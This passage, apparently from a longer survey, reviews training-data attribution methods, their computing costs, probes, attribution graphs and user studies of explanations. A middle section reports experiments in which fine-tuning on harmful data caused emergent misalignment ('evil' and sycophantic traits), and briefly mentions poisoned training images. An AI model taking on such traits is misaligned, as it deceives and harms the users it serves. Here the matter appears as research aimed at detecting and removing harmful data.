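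Nayak and colleagues found that the original rule did badly on three of five tasks. In a separate experiment, they used round-robin, which had done well in earlier research, to compare LESS with two similarity measures that need less computation, one using embeddings from the language model and the other using embeddings from a small text encoder. They selected between 500 and 10,000 examples and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on them.

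The gradients did contain useful information, since LESS gave the lowest loss on the queries for all five tasks and was the only method whose scores reliably predicted that loss. But the lowest loss didn't always bring the best answers. LESS scored best on three of the five tasks, and embeddings from the language model scored best on school mathematics. As the number of examples grew, a random selection often matched or beat many of the methods. With a different pool of candidates, both kinds of embedding did as well as LESS or better.

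### Does selection repay its cost?

Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, found similarly small gains for LESS. They selected 5% of a pool of instructions with each method and fine-tuned two language models. They also proposed CIGA, which computes gradients in only one layer, at one checkpoint, and combines them with the similarity of the texts. The table shows the difference from a random selection, in percentage points. It also gives averages without TyDiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, because they used that test to choose two of CIGA's settings.

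| Training data | Llama 2 7B, five tasks | Llama 2 7B, without TyDiQA | Qwen3 4B, five tasks | Qwen3 4B, without TyDiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar texts | +0.6 | +1.1 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| TracIn | +0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| LESS | +0.7 | −0.5 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| CIGA | +2.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.1 |
| The whole pool | +2.5 | +2.8 | −1.1 | +0.3 |

With Llama, LESS did only slightly better than choosing the most similar texts, and without TyDiQA it did worse than random selection. CIGA's lead over text similarity also disappeared without TyDiQA. With Qwen, LESS and CIGA kept a small lead over text similarity, but TracIn trailed it.

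The difference in computing time was much larger. LESS took 74.1 GPU hours, 70 of them to compute gradients, and CIGA took 21.4. Comparing the texts for CIGA took six minutes. A warm-up pass over 5% of the pool took about an hour, which suggests that one pass over the whole pool would take about 20 hours. If so, selecting data with LESS took nearly four times as long as one pass of ordinary training on the whole pool would.

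Selection can still be worthwhile if we reuse the gradients. They don't depend on the target task, so LESS would take about 15 hours per task if they were shared across five tasks. But both studies compared methods that selected the same number of examples, so they didn't account for the time saved by faster methods. With the same total computing time, a team using text similarity could have used the other 74 hours for more training.

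LESS's selections also depended partly on how the queries were worded. Gu and colleagues rewrote the queries in five ways without changing their content. For Llama, two of the resulting selections shared, on average, 48% of the examples that appeared in either. On one task, where only the instructions changed, the overlap was 23%. CIGA raised these figures to 58% and 49%.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the computation or avoid near-duplicates. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) uses smaller models in place of the large one to compute influence. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) compares the candidates with one another as well as with the queries, and gives more weight to early checkpoints.

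Simpler rules have improved too. *OnceSelect* (2026) notes that selecting examples by a model's embeddings can remain competitive even in very large pools. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a filter that uses GPT-2 to estimate each example's difficulty. A larger model fine-tuned on the filtered examples often did as well as one fine-tuned on all of them.

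### The best examples to train on next

Even perfect attribution scores might not show which data to use next. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that the examples with the most influence so far need not be the best for further training. A model may gain nothing more from examples it has already learned from, and other examples may become useful only once it has learned the basics.

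The squaring network is an extreme case, because it learned everything from the example 2 and more training on that example would change nothing.

The argument applies most strongly to scores from a finished training run. It is weaker against LESS, which estimates how each candidate would affect a model that is about to be fine-tuned. But LESS still scores every candidate before the main training begins, so it can't detect when the model has learned enough from one kind of example. Deng and colleagues tested online selection, which avoids this problem by rescoring candidates during training.

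Removing the documents that most influence an unwanted behaviour can also do little to reduce it. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment on a small language model that sometimes produced toxic text. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced it by no more than 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced toxicity by 33% but worsened the model's perplexity by 21%. The document scores had combined the influence of toxic passages with that of common words and stray tokens in harmless text. Penalising small clusters of influential tokens during training cut toxicity by a factor of four to ten.

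Matlin and colleagues think attribution is worth the computation if it reveals general properties of useful data. An attribution ranking applies only to the training run it was computed for, but a property such as "worked solutions help with arithmetic" could guide many later runs without new attribution scores. They want researchers to test such rules on new data against methods that need less computation, giving each approach the same total computation and counting what was used to discover the rules. They say their position fails if the rules don't outperform the other methods. They report no experiments of their own.

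Rules for choosing training data that need little compute don't always work either. Matlin and colleagues cite studies in which choosing English web documents for pretraining by their similarity to a reference collection did no better than choosing them at random.

### What each explanation costs

The computation needed per explanation depends on how many explanations we need. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 to build their datamodels. They explained 60,000 images this way, so the average was only 85 seconds of training per image.

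The figures in the table come from different networks, datasets and hardware, so they show rough orders of magnitude and can't be used to rank methods with similar figures. The gigabyte sizes for kernel surrogates, TracIn and SGD-influence assume four bytes per number.

| Method and source | One-off cost | Cost per explanation | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour wrapper box (Su and colleagues) | One pass over the training data | Under 1 second | One embedding per training example |
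| kNN-LM (Khandelwal and colleagues; storage from Wei and colleagues) | One pass over the text, then about 2 hours on a CPU | About 6 milliseconds per token | Nearly 500 GB with GPT-2 small |
| Influence functions (Yeh and colleagues) | None | 267 seconds | Network and training data |
| Representer points (Yeh and colleagues) | 7 seconds | 0.1 seconds | One embedding per training example |
| DualView (Yolcu and colleagues) | 42 seconds on a CPU | A few milliseconds at most | Embeddings of examples with non-zero scores |
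| Datamodels (Ilyas and colleagues) | About 1,400 GPU hours for 300,000 networks | One linear fit | 50,000 weights per query |
| Kernel surrogate, projected trace kernel (Engel and colleagues) | 1.12 GPU hours, plus fitting | The query's gradients and 50,000 comparisons | About 2 GB of shortened gradients |
| TracIn on ImageNet (Pruthi and colleagues) | Gradients of 1.28 million images at three checkpoints | One nearest-neighbour search | About 23 GB of shortened gradients |
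| SGD-influence (Hara and colleagues) | Saving every training step | One pass backwards through the record | About 440 GB for 10,000 steps of ResNet-18 |
| LESS (Gu and colleagues) | 74.1 GPU hours | Under 1 minute per target task | One shortened gradient per candidate and checkpoint |
| LIME (Ribeiro and colleagues) | None | One run of the network per altered copy, plus a linear fit | None |
| Cross-layer transcoder (Draye and colleagues) | 136 GPU hours for a model with about a billion parameters | One run of the model, plus building the graph | The transcoder's parameters |

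## Do they help people probe a network?

Both kinds of explanation can help people probe a network, mainly by suggesting what to test. Researchers have used them to form hypotheses that later experiments supported. There is less evidence that they help people notice a network's errors or predict what it will do.

"Probing" a network can mean training a small classifier on its embeddings to find out what they encode. It can also mean examining the network to predict its behaviour or find its faults, as Engel and colleagues did when they traced wrong answers to poisoned training images.

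### What a linear probe can find

To build a linear probe, we choose a property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, and collect inputs labelled for it. We run the inputs through the network, store the embeddings from one layer, and fit a linear classifier that predicts the property from

w·h + b,

where h is an embedding and w and b are the probe's own parameters. A positive result means "past tense". The network itself doesn't change. If the probe is accurate on new sentences, the layer encodes tense in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. Barez and colleagues write that such probes became popular through studies of whether grammatical categories or sentence length could be read from a layer's activations.

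Unlike a surrogate, which learns to predict the network's output, a probe learns to predict a property that the network may never output. A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't measure fidelity to the network's output.

The network may not use the property that a probe detects. Suppose a hidden layer of the squaring network stores two numbers, x and x², and the output layer copies the second and ignores the first. A linear probe on this layer can separate positive inputs from negative ones perfectly, yet the network gives the same output for 1.5 and −1.5. If we set the first number to zero, the probe stops working, but the output for 1.5 is still 2.25.

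A linear probe can also miss information. If the layer stored only x, no linear probe could detect whether x was more than 1 away from zero, because such values lie on both sides of the others. Later layers could still compute this from x.

The probe's weights, w, also define a direction in the space of embeddings. Researchers call this direction a concept vector and can use it to investigate which training examples taught the network the concept.

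### Which examples taught the network a concept?

An influence function usually measures effects on the loss for one query, so it may favour training examples that merely share the query's wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, measure effects on a concept instead. If v is the concept vector and a(x) is the query's embedding, v·a(x) shows how strongly the concept is active. Their method uses the gradient of this number in place of the gradient of the query's loss. The effect of removing training example z is then

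change in the concept's activation ≈ (1/n) · (gradient of v·a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z).

A negative result means that the concept would be less active without z, so z was strengthening it.

Kowal and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave on other subjects too. They fine-tuned two models with seven to eight billion parameters on bad medical advice, insecure code, objectionable opinions or faulty mathematics, each mixed with an equal number of harmless examples. They then ranked the examples by influence on a trait, either "evil" or sycophancy, and retrained the models without the highest-ranked examples or with only those. Another language model scored the results from 0 to 100.

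Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the trait score in every setting. Training on only the top 10% to 20% sometimes produced a more "evil" model than training on the full mixture. On insecure code, training on the full dataset gave an evil score near 1, while training on only the selected examples gave a score about ten times as high. Kowal and colleagues report that concept-based scores did better than ordinary influence functions for every dataset and both traits.

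Deletion had little effect in Luo and colleagues' experiments. It may have worked better here because half of each dataset was deliberately harmful.

Kowal and colleagues also tried two faster approximations. The projection difference subtracts the embedding of the model's own answer from the embedding of the training answer to the same prompt, then takes the dot product of the result with v. The vector filter takes the dot product of v with the training answer's embedding alone. If the training answer scores 3 along v and the model's own answer scores 2.8, the vector filter gives 3, which suggests a strong effect, while the projection difference gives 0.2. The projection difference is more informative here because the model already answers this way and has little to learn from the example.

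Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 seconds with the projection difference and 1,170 seconds with the full method, excluding the time to estimate the curvature. The fast methods did well when the harmful training data resembled the test questions. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on faulty mathematics, which has little in common with questions that reveal an "evil" character.

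On a real collection of conversations, however, the vector filter did best. Fine-tuning on the whole collection raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the filter ranked safest also raised the instruction score to 67, but the evil score rose only to 0.8. The evil score generally rose with the amount of training data, so part of this improvement may come from using less data.

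Retraining can confirm that a group of examples strengthened a trait, but it may not show why. For one question about revenge, Kowal and colleagues sorted the influential data by topic. The ordinary influence function favoured topics such as legal terms and tax relief, while the concept-based scores favoured slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. The concept-based topics seem to explain an "evil" answer better. But Matlin and colleagues warn that a readable label is only a hypothesis, because shared words or the source of a text could produce the same score.

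### Which examples built a part of the network?

Attribution can also target one component of a network. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, study induction heads, which are attention units that continue repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned "Vistula river" and the word "Vistula" appears again, an induction head raises the probability that "river" comes next. To find the training examples that helped form such a head, they replace the query's loss with a measure of how well the head does this and restrict the influence calculation to the head's own parameters.

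They tested the scores by rerunning part of the training of four small language models, with 14 million to 160 million parameters, keeping the random settings and data order fixed. Leaving out the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating those examples made the heads form sooner. Leaving out or repeating random examples had little effect.

The models eventually reached similar scores either way, so the chosen examples affected when the heads formed more than whether they did. The heads kept developing even when Chen and colleagues blocked parameter updates from a random 95% of the examples in one stretch of training.

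Many of the influential texts were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX, database records and apparent gibberish that repeated the same few letters. This makes sense for a unit that copies repeated patterns, but a quality filter might have removed such texts. Chen and colleagues tested the idea by having a language model describe the patterns and write programs to generate more of them. Adding the generated text raised the head scores by about 10% to 16% across the four models.

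Chen and colleagues also measured in-context learning, meaning how much better a model predicts tokens late in a passage than tokens near the start. It improved when induction heads formed sooner and worsened when they formed later. They call this causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, but acknowledge possible hidden confounders. For example, repetitive text could help the heads form and separately improve in-context learning. Disabling the heads in a trained model tests the connection more directly, and they cite a 2025 study by Crosbie and Shutova where this impaired learning from examples in a prompt.

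For two larger models, with one billion and seven billion parameters, Chen and colleagues inspected the top-ranked texts but didn't retrain.

### Testing a hypothesis from an attribution graph

An attribution graph suggests how a language model gets from a prompt to its answer. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues used these graphs to study the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph contains features for Dallas and Texas, and features that make "Austin" more likely. It suggests that the model first identifies the state and then finds its capital. The model might instead have learned to link Dallas directly to Austin, with the Texas features active but unimportant.

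We can test this by weakening the Texas features and strengthening the California ones, without changing the features for cities and capitals. The answer should change to "Sacramento" if the model works in two steps, and stay "Austin" if it uses only the direct link. We have to run this test on the original model because the graph describes a replacement model, which may work differently.

Someone has to interpret a graph before testing it. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, write that a graph for a short factual prompt typically contains 600 to 5,000 features, and that an experienced reader reportedly needs about two hours per prompt. They automate the work by running each feature on four or five related prompts and recording which words activate it. On the Dallas prompt, for example, one feature responded most to "is", as if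 it detected that word. On the other prompts it responded to "is", "the" or "as", usually just before "capital", so the software labelled it as promoting the word "capital". The software then groups features that have the same role and name.

For the Dallas prompt, this method sorted 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight groups. Birardi and Paulo tested the groups on Gemma-2-2B by weakening the features for one state and strengthening those for Texas, while letting the attention patterns change. They did this for each of the other 49 states, and the model's answer switched to "Austin" in 40 cases. Hand-labelled groups succeeded in 38 cases and random features in none.

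They then tried swaps between all pairs of states, as well as swaps in three other domains. The table shows how often the model gave the intended new answer. The last column shows the results when they used the features with the most influence in the graph, regardless of their labels.

| Question | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
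| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a product's maker | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labels clearly pick out features that matter, but these success rates are best-case figures. For each pair of states, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of the city, state and capital features, adjusted the strength if necessary, and counted the best result. A single combination chosen in advance would succeed less often. They tested the random features the same way, so counting the best result doesn't explain why the labelled features did better.

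Some of the combinations also strengthened features for the new answer. Strengthening the features that promote "Sacramento" could produce that answer whether or not the model had identified California first. We can't tell from the overall success rate whether the model works in two steps, because only the swaps that change the state features alone test that.

### Can people predict what a model will do?

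In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations make models more simulatable, meaning that people can better predict their outputs. The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 predictions. The models classified film reviews by whether they were positive, or people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

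In one task, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They studied the same 16 examples again with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the other task, they saw an input and the model's output, and predicted its output for an altered version of the input. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The model was wrong on half of the original inputs, so participants couldn't succeed just by guessing the correct label.

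The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw the explanations. The first two columns of figures group the answers by type of data, and the last two group the same answers by task. The combined explanations included LIME, prototypes and two other methods.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | New inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 | +11.25 | +5.70 | +5.25 |
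| Prototypes | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | +9.53 |
| Combined | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Only LIME's improvement on income records and the prototypes' improvement on altered inputs were statistically significant. Both had margins of error of almost nine points, so the true gains could be very small. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons across five kinds of explanation, and at the usual 5% threshold we would expect about one significant result even if none of the explanations helped.

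The study also doesn't cleanly compare examples with surrogates. LIME explained an ordinary network, while the prototypes came from a separate network that classifies each input by its most similar prototype. Participants who saw a prototype also saw which words or features made the input similar to it.

Explanations could fail in ways that participants couldn't easily detect. Replacing three words in one film review reversed the model's output, even though LIME had given those words weights close to zero.

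Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". On income records, the combined explanations averaged 5.10 and the prototypes 4.20, although the combined explanations hardly improved participants' predictions of the model. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions. For film reviews, they estimated that accuracy at a rating of 5 differed from accuracy at a rating of 4 by between −2.9 and +5.2 points. People may therefore rate an explanation highly even if it doesn't help them predict the model.

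### Can people catch its mistakes?

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 members of the public to judge whether an image classifier was right. Each participant saw 30 test images with the classifier's label and its confidence. Some also saw a heatmap highlighting parts of the image, and others saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class. (The heatmaps didn't come from surrogate models, so the study doesn't test LIME.) About half saw everyday images, and the rest saw images of dog breeds.

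| Shown with the label and confidence | Everyday images | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Heatmap made without the classifier | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On everyday images, participants who saw neighbours did significantly better than those who saw GradCAM or the heatmap made without the classifier. For instance, a bird mislabelled "lorikeet" looks wrong beside three real lorikeets whose colours differ from its own. The comparison helps someone catch the error but doesn't show why the network made it.

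On dog breeds, participants were significantly less accurate when they saw the neighbours than when they saw only the label and confidence. A third of the test images had been altered to fool the classifier, and for these the neighbours often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, which encouraged participants to accept the wrong label. On unaltered dog photographs, weighted to reflect how often easy and hard cases occur, participants who saw neighbours were right 82.88% of the time, compared with 81.14% for a rule that accepted labels above a fixed confidence.

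The scores are also hard to interpret because two-thirds of the labels in the test were wrong. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, higher than the average in any of the dog groups.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test on everyday images with 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who saw neighbours averaged 76.67%, compared with 68% for the five who saw GradCAM heatmaps. These groups are too small for a precise estimate, but the difference is in the same direction as in the larger study.

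A user who sees only neighbours from the predicted class can't tell whether the image looks even more like another class. *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by choosing influential examples that support or oppose a prediction, and by separating those with the predicted label from those with another. If the prediction seems right, AIDE shows supporting examples with the predicted label and with other labels. If it seems wrong, AIDE adds opposing examples. It favours examples that resemble the query but differ from one another.

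To test whether AIDE could reveal a rule that a network had learned, Nematov and colleagues relabelled short text messages that contained question marks so that most of them counted as spam. For messages that fitted this rule, 88% of AIDE's supporting examples also followed it, compared with 52% for ordinary influence functions. However, AIDE's final selection gives similarity four times the weight of influence, and the researchers didn't compare AIDE with a plain search for similar messages, which might have done as well.

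Nematov and colleagues also ran a user study, and they conclude from all their tests that AIDE overcomes limitations of earlier methods. Finding examples of a planted rule is a useful check on the software, but it doesn't measure how often people would work out the rule from those examples.
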